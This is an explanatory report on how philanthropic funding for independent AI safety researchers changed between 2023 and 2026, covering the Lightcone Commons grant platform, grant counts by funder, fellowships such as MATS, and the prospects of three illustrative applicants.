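| Jaan Tallinn | $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Anonymous donor | at least $3M |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund | about $2M |
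| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |
| Total | about $24.3M |

Habryka expected to distribute $15–25 million in this round and hoped for similar amounts every three months. Two rounds of $20 million each would exceed everything the LTFF gave away in nine years.

The plan depended heavily on Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn would contribute only if other funders gave $10 million. They had offered about $14.3 million, but without Moskovitz the total would have been only $9.3 million. Any funder could leave before the final allocation. Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

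Habryka had run only one similar round before, Lightspeed Grants in 2023. About 600 applicants asked for roughly $150 million. He thought $15–20 million of that met his usual standard, and that with more time he might have found another $5–10 million, for a total of $20–30 million. At the time he expected Lightspeed to distribute only $5–10 million, about a quarter to a third of that total. A Lightcone Commons round of the planned size could have paid for most or all of the $20–30 million, though the field has grown since.

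Independent researchers share this money with charities, companies and political groups. Each funder decides what to support. Tallinn gives mostly to work on advanced AI, but he has also funded longevity research and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Habryka planned to announce the grants around 23 October. By mid-November the platform had decided on the grants and published a report on the round, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*.

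### Applying without a charity or company

Applicants to Lightcone Commons explain what they are working on, what they would do with funding and who is involved, and then give practical details. They can arrange the first three answers however they like. The application is a live document, so researchers can later add the result of a successful experiment.

Lightcone Commons helps independent researchers most after a funder decides to support them. If Lightcone judges the work to be charitable, it acts as the fiscal sponsor itself. If not, a company that Lightcone controls can sign a contract with the researcher, and funders who are not limited to charitable grants can pay. Applicants therefore don't need to have a sponsor already, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires, and they don't need a speculation grant either.

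One application can reach several funders. Habryka imported recent proposals from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a new website where projects look for funding. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* explains that people who apply through that fund, which the research organisation Ought sponsors, also enter the standard round. Evaluators can also recommend someone who never applied, which favours researchers who publish their work on LessWrong.

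Sharing applications this widely reduces applicants' privacy. By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform can read them, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns that any of these people may consult outsiders or reveal publicly that someone applied. An engineer hoping to leave a job for alignment research may not want their employer to find out that way. Applicants can leave very sensitive details out of the form and ask evaluators to contact them directly.

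### Researchers in India and Russia

People in any country can apply, but Habryka has found it almost impossible to send money to India or Russia. A reader in India suggested a solution in the comments on his announcement. India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 restricts gifts from abroad but excludes payments for services in the ordinary course of business. Someone who already does paid research for foreign clients might therefore receive a research contract from Lightcone's company instead of a charitable grant.

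Habryka thought this was a fair point. He had experience making grants in India but not paying for services there, and he promised to look into it. According to the application page in mid-November, people in both countries were still unlikely to receive a grant. The reader's proposal would do less for beginners, who may never have sold research abroad. The reader also said that working as an independent researcher from India was already quite difficult.

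### How long applicants wait

Someone who applied by 23 August could expect a decision in about two months and the money within another month. Someone who applied on 1 September would hear around 23 January 2027 and might be paid in late February. If their previous stipend ended in December, they would have to live on savings for about two months.

One reader of the announcement calculated that applicants would wait between two and five months, and complained that this was slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that only the first round needed an early closing date and that later applicants would wait about two months on average. He hoped to switch to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. He expected Lightcone Commons to become by far the fastest funder of its size.

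A two-month turnaround would still be about twice the LTFF's median in 2022 and early 2023, though close to its average over the fund's history. Lightcone says charitable grants in general take more than six months on average. Its own schedule is faster than that, but applicants used to the LTFF at its fastest will find it slow until the monthly rounds begin.

Applicants who need money quickly may get a *direct grant*, which works much like SFF's speculation grants. A funder gives a chosen grantor a budget to spend immediately. If the next round awards money to a project the grantor funded, that money replenishes the budget. If the project narrowly misses out, the funder can still restore part of what the grantor spent. Habryka wants to eventually get most successful applicants at least part of their money within one or two weeks, but he planned only a limited number of direct grants for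 the first round.

Funders who confirm their grants must pay within two months. Lightcone will exclude any funder that doesn't from all later rounds, and will try to find someone else to pay the affected projects. This is better protection than the FTX Future Fund's grantees had, since when several funders share a grant, one funder's failure need not ruin it. But a researcher who quits a job as soon as the recommendation arrives still takes a risk.

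### Who reads the applications

Lightcone's staff read every application first. They give it one to five stars, label its subject and add a score from Pangram, a service that detects text written by AI. One reader asked Habryka whether the staff would in effect decide where the money went. Evaluators are free to ignore the stars, but a busy evaluator with hundreds of proposals will probably begin with those the staff liked.

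Unlike at SFF, evaluators don't have to look at every proposal. Mowshowitz, who had found SFF's workload unmanageable, planned to skip proposals outside his main interests. Evaluators should therefore know more about the projects they judge, but a proposal on an obscure subject might get no serious reader.

This makes the choice of evaluators more important. Those confirmed for the first round included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, Parikh and Habryka. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent many years on theoretical questions about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had steered researchers with new theories of alignment towards other subjects in its 2025 call. Those researchers could expect better-informed evaluators here, though the evaluators might not judge their work more favourably.

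Evaluators receive a 2% fee, so if $20 million were divided equally among seven of them, each would earn about $57,000 in fees. Habryka asks new evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours of initial work, plus 20 to 30 hours in each round. The pay should attract capable people, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what rich funders already like, because a funder who disagrees can choose another evaluator.

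Mowshowitz worried that this role could distort his thinking and relationships. Evaluators may direct more money than they will earn in a lifetime, and could always do more to influence where it goes. He had seen no such damage at SFF and had become less worried, but intended to watch for it. He deals with the pressure by reminding himself that people trust his judgement because he spends his time understanding the world and writing about it.

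### Grants to friends and former colleagues

The LTFF decided to distribute money through a platform run by one of its own managers, which created an obvious conflict of interest. Lightcone agreed to waive the 3% platform fee and the 2% evaluators' fee for the LTFF, giving up about $100,000 on $2 million.

A commenter on Parikh's announcement welcomed this but thought fees were the smaller part of the problem. The commenter expected many grants to go to friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers because the field is so small, and considered this unavoidable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

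Habryka's main safeguard is openness among the people on the platform. Funders can read evaluators' explanations, compare their rankings and watch recordings of their debates before committing money. Other evaluators can object in writing. A funder who suspects favouritism is free to stop using an evaluator's recommendations.

These checks have gaps. Evaluators are encouraged but not required to explain their choices, and they can limit who sees an assessment. Some may use pseudonyms, although Habryka expects funders to trust them less. His announcement includes no rule that evaluators must step aside when a friend applies. The others can't outvote a biased evaluator, because nobody can block a grant that someone else wants to pay for. At the LTFF, a low score from a second manager could at least lower the average.

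A strict ban on evaluators judging applicants they know would also do harm, because the person who best understands an unusual piece of research has often worked with its author. The decision might then fall to people who know much less. A public list of grants that went to an evaluator's friends or colleagues would let funders keep using that evaluator's expertise and still notice favouritism. It would be particularly useful to applicants from outside Berkeley and London, who have no other way to tell whether they were rejected because of their work or their lack of contacts.

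### The ARM Fund and the question of a record

Some of the LTFF's managers planned to keep making small grants part-time at the ARM Fund, which Parikh manages and which they had created in 2023 for donors interested only in AI. The ARM Fund contributed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons, the same amount as the LTFF. Researchers whose earlier work impressed those managers can therefore still reach some of them, while researchers they turned down can get a fresh judgement from the Transformative AI Fund.

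Because the Transformative AI Fund is new, donors know little about how it will perform. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* describes it as a successor to the LTFF with a different team, and notes that Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it. Parikh saw the new name as a way to make this clear. He thought the LTFF's reputation belonged to the people who had chosen its grants, so Lundin should build his own.

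Lightcone Commons has more experience to draw on because SFF and Lightspeed used its underlying software to distribute over $100 million. That is good evidence that the system can handle many applications and divide costs between funders, but it doesn't show that the grants were wise.

A reader of Mowshowitz's article asked why funders should rely on Lightcone when it often seemed close to bankruptcy. The platform's fees may improve Lightcone's finances. At the full 3% fee, a $20 million round would bring in $600,000, or $2.4 million over four rounds, although Lightcone charges large funders less. Funders can also pay grantees directly from their own accounts, so those grants could still go ahead if Lightcone failed. Researchers who needed Lightcone as their fiscal sponsor would have to find another.

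## What the changes did to an unaffiliated researcher's chances

Newcomers to AI safety could find money more easily at the end of 2026 than three years earlier. Experienced theorists could apply for large sums, but their chances depended on the tastes of a few people. Researchers in countries such as India and Russia gained little. The improvement came late. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made only 20 grants in 2025, about a tenth of its 2023 total. The big increase in small grants began in 2026 with BlueDot Impact, which had previously concentrated on AI safety courses.

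### Counting grants to individuals

Nobody publishes a yearly count of grants to unaffiliated alignment researchers. The broadest collection of records is Trace, a database that Manifund opened in August 2026. At launch it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants, according to *Announcing Trace*. AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have got some wrong, according to the notes to *Trace*. Where funders publish nothing, Manifund adds its own estimates. For example, it puts the lifetime giving of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which fills urgent gaps, at $47 million, but can itemise only 9% of that. An estimate like this helps with a funder's total but can't be used to count the individuals it paid.

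The LTFF's lists allow a closer count because they describe each grant. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) itemises the awards from May 2023 to the following spring. By a rough count, 73 of them paid for one person's technical alignment research or training, excluding tuition. These grants totalled about $2.5 million, roughly two-fifths of what the fund recommended for all causes. The median grant was $32,000. The most common length was six months, and only five of the stipends lasted a year.

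No later list is detailed enough to repeat this count, so the best substitute is the number of grants from the funders most open to individuals. The figures from 2024 onwards come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and all of them include some grants to organisations and to other causes.

| Funder and period | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16M | $37,000 |
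| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 159 | about $6.3M | $39,000 |
| LTFF, 2024 | 100–200 | $5–6M | – |
| LTFF, 2025 | 20 | $1.16M | $58,000 |
| Manifund, 2025 | 144 projects | $5.9M | $41,000 |
| Manifund, 2026 to 1 November | about 167 projects | $7.05M | $42,000 |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 to 1 November | about 1,249 | $9.1M | $7,300 |

BlueDot's average combines two very different kinds of grant. By November it had made 1,181 *rapid grants* averaging just under $3,000, which might pay for a conference or some computing, but not for six months' rent. It had also made 95 *career transition grants* averaging $59,000, which are much closer to the LTFF's old stipends. BlueDot launched these in May and awarded more of them in six months than the LTFF awarded solo alignment grants in almost a year. But BlueDot's grants also cover biosecurity and policy, so the number for alignment alone was lower.

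These records leave out a lot. At the grantees' request, Zhang and colleagues omitted 13 grants worth $530,000 and removed the names from another 25. Bergal and colleagues left out 52 grantees in the previous report. EA Funds' public database is missing about 123 LTFF grants, worth $4.9 million. A grant may also be listed under a host's name, as with Jay Bailey's second LTFF grant, $50,000 for six months' work on Joseph Bloom's interpretability project, which appears under AI Safety Support.

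Other entries count the same money twice. If Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot and BlueDot pays a researcher, both grants enter the records. Rejected applicants rarely appear, so an applicant's odds could fall even as the number of awards rises. But these gaps don't explain the drop to 20 grants in 2025, because EA Funds' database and its separate payout chart agree exactly on that year.

### The funder table for 2025

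Manifund's bulletin lists about $566 million of AI safety giving in 2025. Each funder's average grant size gives a first idea of whom it could fund.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1.76M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $34.3M | 88 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $370,000 |
| LTFF | $1.16M | 20 | $58,000 |
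| Manifund | $5.9M | 144 | $41,000 |

Manifund and the LTFF together gave out about $7 million, or 1.3% of the money listed. Coefficient Giving's average grant was about 55 times the LTFF's median solo grant from 2023–24.

Manifund pays organisations as well as individuals, so the 1.3% figure does not measure individuals' share of the money. AISTOF gave $1.75 million through the site in 2025, in 17 grants averaging $103,000. Without those grants, Manifund's average falls to about $29,000 per project. Manifund's regrantors have given about $25,000 per project over the life of the programme, but one of their most popular recipients is Lightcone Infrastructure, an established organisation.

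Large grants often end up paying individuals. Coefficient Giving's smallest listed grant is $12,000, but some of the $25.6 million it gave BlueDot in 2025, over three years, later reached people as grants of a few thousand dollars. The average grant size therefore doesn't show whether money went to a laboratory's payroll or to stipends for individuals.

Whether funders accept applications from strangers is a better guide to an unaffiliated researcher's chances than the size of the average grant. Six of the bulletin's thirteen funders accept general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund and a new German fund. By the bulletin's estimates, these six or their predecessors gave $42 million in 2025 and will give $142 million in 2026. Their share of the total rises only from 7% to 8%, so the money open to researchers without contacts more than triples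 mainly because total funding grew.

The calculation treats Coefficient Giving as closed, although it accepts applications for particular calls. It also counts SFF as open, although independent researchers can use it only through a sponsor. Without SFF and Lightcone Commons, whose grants are often large, the open funds grew from $7 million to $33 million, still less than 2% of the total.

### Fellowships in place of stipends

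Many people who might have lived on an LTFF grant in 2023 could join a paid fellowship instead by 2026. Sixteen of the 73 solo alignment grants in the LTFF's list funded projects begun at the MATS mentorship programme or extensions of those projects. MATS now funds its own extensions, so fellows who receive one no longer need a separate fund to approve their work.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Other support |
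|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 of computing, housing |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month of computing, housing, meals, travel |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $24,000 of computing, housing, food, travel |
| MATS extension | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month | Mentorship and computing |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month of computing, shared office |

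A six-month MATS extension pays $46,080, slightly more than a six-month LTFF stipend of $42,000. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* calculates that Anthropic's stipend comes to a little over $65,000 for four months. That is about twice the LTFF's median solo grant, and it covers a shorter period.

The number of places matters as much as the pay. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's guide for applicants says about 75% of fellows continue into an extension, and its autumn announcement gives a figure of over 80%. If 75% of the summer fellows continue, that cohort alone will produce 90 long stipends, more than the LTFF's 73, though some of the 90 will be for policy work.

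Getting into MATS is much harder than getting an LTFF grant was. At the 4–7% acceptance rate that MATS has reported, 120 places would mean about 1,700 to 3,000 applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists other competitive programmes, including the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, Constellation's Astra, and the theory-oriented PIBBSS and Iliad fellowships. The same person can apply to all of them, so adding up their places would overstate how many people they help.

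A fellowship also funds a different kind of work, usually a project that a mentor wants to supervise. Anthropic expects its fellows to work on experiments that match the company's research priorities and to produce something public, such as a paper. Over 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers. This arrangement suits a newcomer who needs guidance and a reference, but it is a poor fit for a theorist with an unpopular research plan, who would first have to find a mentor who believed in it.

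When the main MATS programme ends, fellows apply for the extension, which requires their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work. At a continuation rate of 75–80%, 24 to 30 fellows from a cohort of 120 would leave within three months and need a job, another fellowship or a grant. The rest would need one six to twelve months later. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Such a selective programme would probably have successful alumni even if its training added little, so this figure can't show how many would have failed without it.

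### Three applicants at the end of 2023 and 2026

Several funds that opened in 2026 take applications from people without an employer. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. Applicants submit a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to respond within 21 days. Manifund's Falcon Fund mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide in about a week. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them. ILIAD, which promotes foundational alignment research, also funds individuals outside academia.

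The table below compares three invented applicants. The sums come from actual grants or from the funders' stated ranges.

| Applicant | End of 2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with an empirical project | LTFF or a Manifund regrantor; around $30,000; days to several months | BlueDot, Falcon Fund, GTR or Transformative AI Fund; $3,000–60,000; five days to eight weeks |
| Experienced theorist without an institution | LTFF, or SFF through a sponsor; $80,000–200,000; one to several months | Lightcone Commons, ILIAD, Corrigibility Research Fund, or SFF through a sponsor; $16,500 to over $200,000; often two months or more |
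| Researcher in India | LTFF; around $10,000; one to several months | GTR or Transformative AI Fund, or a fellowship abroad; $15,000–19,000 plus housing for a fellowship; three weeks to several months |

A software engineer new to the field who wanted six months to test an interpretability method on a new kind of language model could have applied to the LTFF at the end of 2023, when its funding bar had only just begun to fall from its peak. The engineer could also have applied to Open Philanthropy for help with changing career. In April 2024, the LTFF gave Danielle Ensign $60,000 for six months of similar work on Mamba, a language model architecture, but Ensign had already been through MATS.

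By the end of 2026, the engineer can ask for up to $20,000, including living costs, on a form that takes about 15 minutes. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* gives an average decision time of five days. If the first results are good, the engineer can apply for a longer stipend. This is an improvement for someone with no contacts, since a few thousand dollars may produce the evidence that larger funders want. The odds of getting a grant are less clear because BlueDot's published totals cover only awards, not applications.

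The longer stipend, BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who will work full-time on changing careers, with a decision in about two weeks. Recipients can't keep even a part-time job, must send BlueDot a short progress report every week, and must return any remaining money if they find a full-time post. LTFF grantees had more freedom but less support. Coefficient Giving handed its own career-change programme to BlueDot in September 2026, so applicants whom BlueDot rejects have one fewer place to apply.

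The theorist has spent five years on a mathematical theory of corrigibility and wants $100,000 for another year. At the end of 2023, a single LTFF grant could have covered all of it. The fund gave David Udell $80,000 in December 2023 for a year of full-time alignment research, and gave John Wentworth $200,000 in January 2024 to continue his work on natural abstractions.

By the end of 2026 the theorist could apply to Lightcone Commons, which expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round and can pay individuals. Several of its evaluators have long been interested in alignment theory. A fund dedicated to the theorist's subject gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500. The theorist would need six grants of that size to pay for the year. The fund also gives prizes for finished work, but these go to people who have already found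 a way to support themselves while doing it.

SFF could still fund a researcher for a full year, and about 40 *speculators* can now approve early grants from a combined budget of roughly $20 million. Wentworth's experience shows the risk of relying on one process. SFF recommended a grant to him in 2026, then withdrew it on 3 October, citing his public statements, which it found objectionable and contrary to its values. SFF had already paid him an earlier speculation grant but would not pay the rest. A salaried researcher who lost a grant this way would usually still have an employer.

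The third applicant lives in India and has a good proposal but no foreign employer. The LTFF was willing to make small grants. Its list from 2023–24 includes $12,000 for four months of research and community building in South Africa, and $8,500 for Sienka Dounia to move from Chad to London and work for three months with a researcher from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China, Russia and Chad. Someone in Dounia's position might therefore have to reach London before BlueDot could pay them. Lightcone Commons is also unlikely to be able to pay people in India or Russia. GTR has no stated geographic restriction, but it is too new to have shown which countries it can pay. That leaves fellowships abroad. MATS pays for travel and housing and helps with American visas, so it may be the best-funded option for an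 Indian researcher who gets in and is free to move. A researcher who can't leave India, for example because they are caring for a parent, is probably no better off than in 2023.

### Why solo grants fell and recovered

A lack of money explains the fall in 2023 but not the one in 2025. When the fund closed in August 2026, it still had $3.7 million, more than three times what it gave away in 2025. The managers' waning interest in the work is a more likely cause. Caleb Parikh attributed this partly to better opportunities elsewhere and the legal difficulty of paying individuals.

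Some small programmes were nevertheless short of money. In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, a website hosted by Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from that round. Funding those 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost $1.8 million, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving promised to the new alignment organisation Resolution that July.

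Funders' preference for organisations is a good explanation for where the new money went. SFF's main round recommended $63 million in 2026, more than twice the top of its planned range and 84% more than in 2025. The number of grants rose by only 31%, so the average grew from $390,000 to $549,000. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says that the established funders were best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks, and that many independent researchers fell outside those groups.

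The preference can be reasonable, because some successful solo projects turn into organisations. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. The LTFF added $100,000 the following April. Timaeus later became part of Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Manifund chose this example to raise money, and it isn't evidence of how often such grants succeed. Still, a funder that only backs organisations relies on someone else to pay for those organisations' first months.

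Growing numbers of applicants probably made some programmes harder to get into. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander for projects of every kind, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, or 6.4%. The rate at grantmaking.ai was 5.7%, and the Corrigibility Research Fund accepted at most 8%. All three are well below the LTFF's 19% in its leanest period and close to the Alignment Project's rate of at most 7.5%. These rates are hard to compare, though, because the programmes differ and a short application form attracts people who would never have filled in a long one. Applicant numbers don't explain the fall in the LTFF's acceptance rate in 2023, since they had not risen by then.

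A shortage of people to judge the applications may have mattered more. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander told rejected applicants that he had sometimes been unable to study a good idea closely enough to feel comfortable supporting it. FAR.AI, a research organisation, has a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to fund academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it can consider only people nominated by established experts because it can't evaluate more, so a researcher without such a contact can't get this funding.

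Better jobs also drew people away from solo work, and at least one funder changed its policy because of them. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for interpretability grants, reasoning that researchers in that area could now find money and jobs elsewhere. More than a third of the 73 solo grants had been for interpretability, so the decision affected the largest group of people the fund supported. Its managers considered the change mild to moderate. That autumn, the fund still counted a six-month stipend for continuing independent research among its borderline cases.

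Employers kept growing after that. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI secured the money in 2025. It planned to expand from 15 researchers to over 30 within a year and to support more than 20 fellows annually. Jobs like these explain why fewer strong candidates might want a solo grant in 2025. But many newcomers evidently still needed money before an employer would take them, since so many people applied for small grants in 2026 and BlueDot could give out 95 career transition grants so quickly.

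### Researchers who stayed independent and researchers who moved on

Grantees usually wrote the descriptions in the LTFF's list themselves, so the list gives some direct evidence of what researchers wanted. Patricio Vercesi, who received $500 towards a laptop in June 2023, wrote that one of his long-term goals was to be employed or funded as an independent AI safety researcher. Bart Bussmann asked for $9,057 to spend two months finding out whether alignment research suited him and to write up the answer. Codruta Lugoj used a four-month stipend of $7,537 to build engineering skills, and hoped to join MATS or become an alignment researcher.

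Sviatoslav Chalnev wanted to stay independent. He received $35,000 in July 2023 for six months of interpretability research, and $40,000 in April 2024 to continue with more speculative ideas. If the first stipend began when the LTFF awarded it, it ended about three months before the second award. Bailey had hoped for a job as a research engineer, but his second stipend, in June 2023, suggests that he needed his fallback.

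The LTFF paid $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, and he reported that the money let him concentrate on research instead of part-time jobs. Four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to accepted him. The fund's managers had compared him with people leaving MATS and judged that a master's student faced smaller personal downsides than an independent researcher, partly because a university offers more company and better protection for mental health.

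Other grantees went to AI companies. Linchuan Zhang believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had paid to study sparse autoencoders, so they could continue that work there. This was a success for funders that treated independent research as a bridge to employment, but at best a mixed result for those that wanted research done outside the companies.

People who fail to get into a programme have a different complaint. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* blames the field for aiming almost all its entry programmes at researchers when other roles are more neglected. Its author finished a highly selective pre-university fellowship and expected to reach the next stage fairly easily, but spent the following six months stuck between programmes. If this criticism is right, some people compete for research places, and later for solo grants, because nobody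 has offered them another way in.

Applicants to the best-known programmes may already have research experience that Bailey lacked in 2022. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), a student describes applying to several fellowships. One reference came from a manager at an insurance company where the student had spent a summer testing AI systems for weaknesses, and the other came from a professor with whom the student had written a conference paper as first author.
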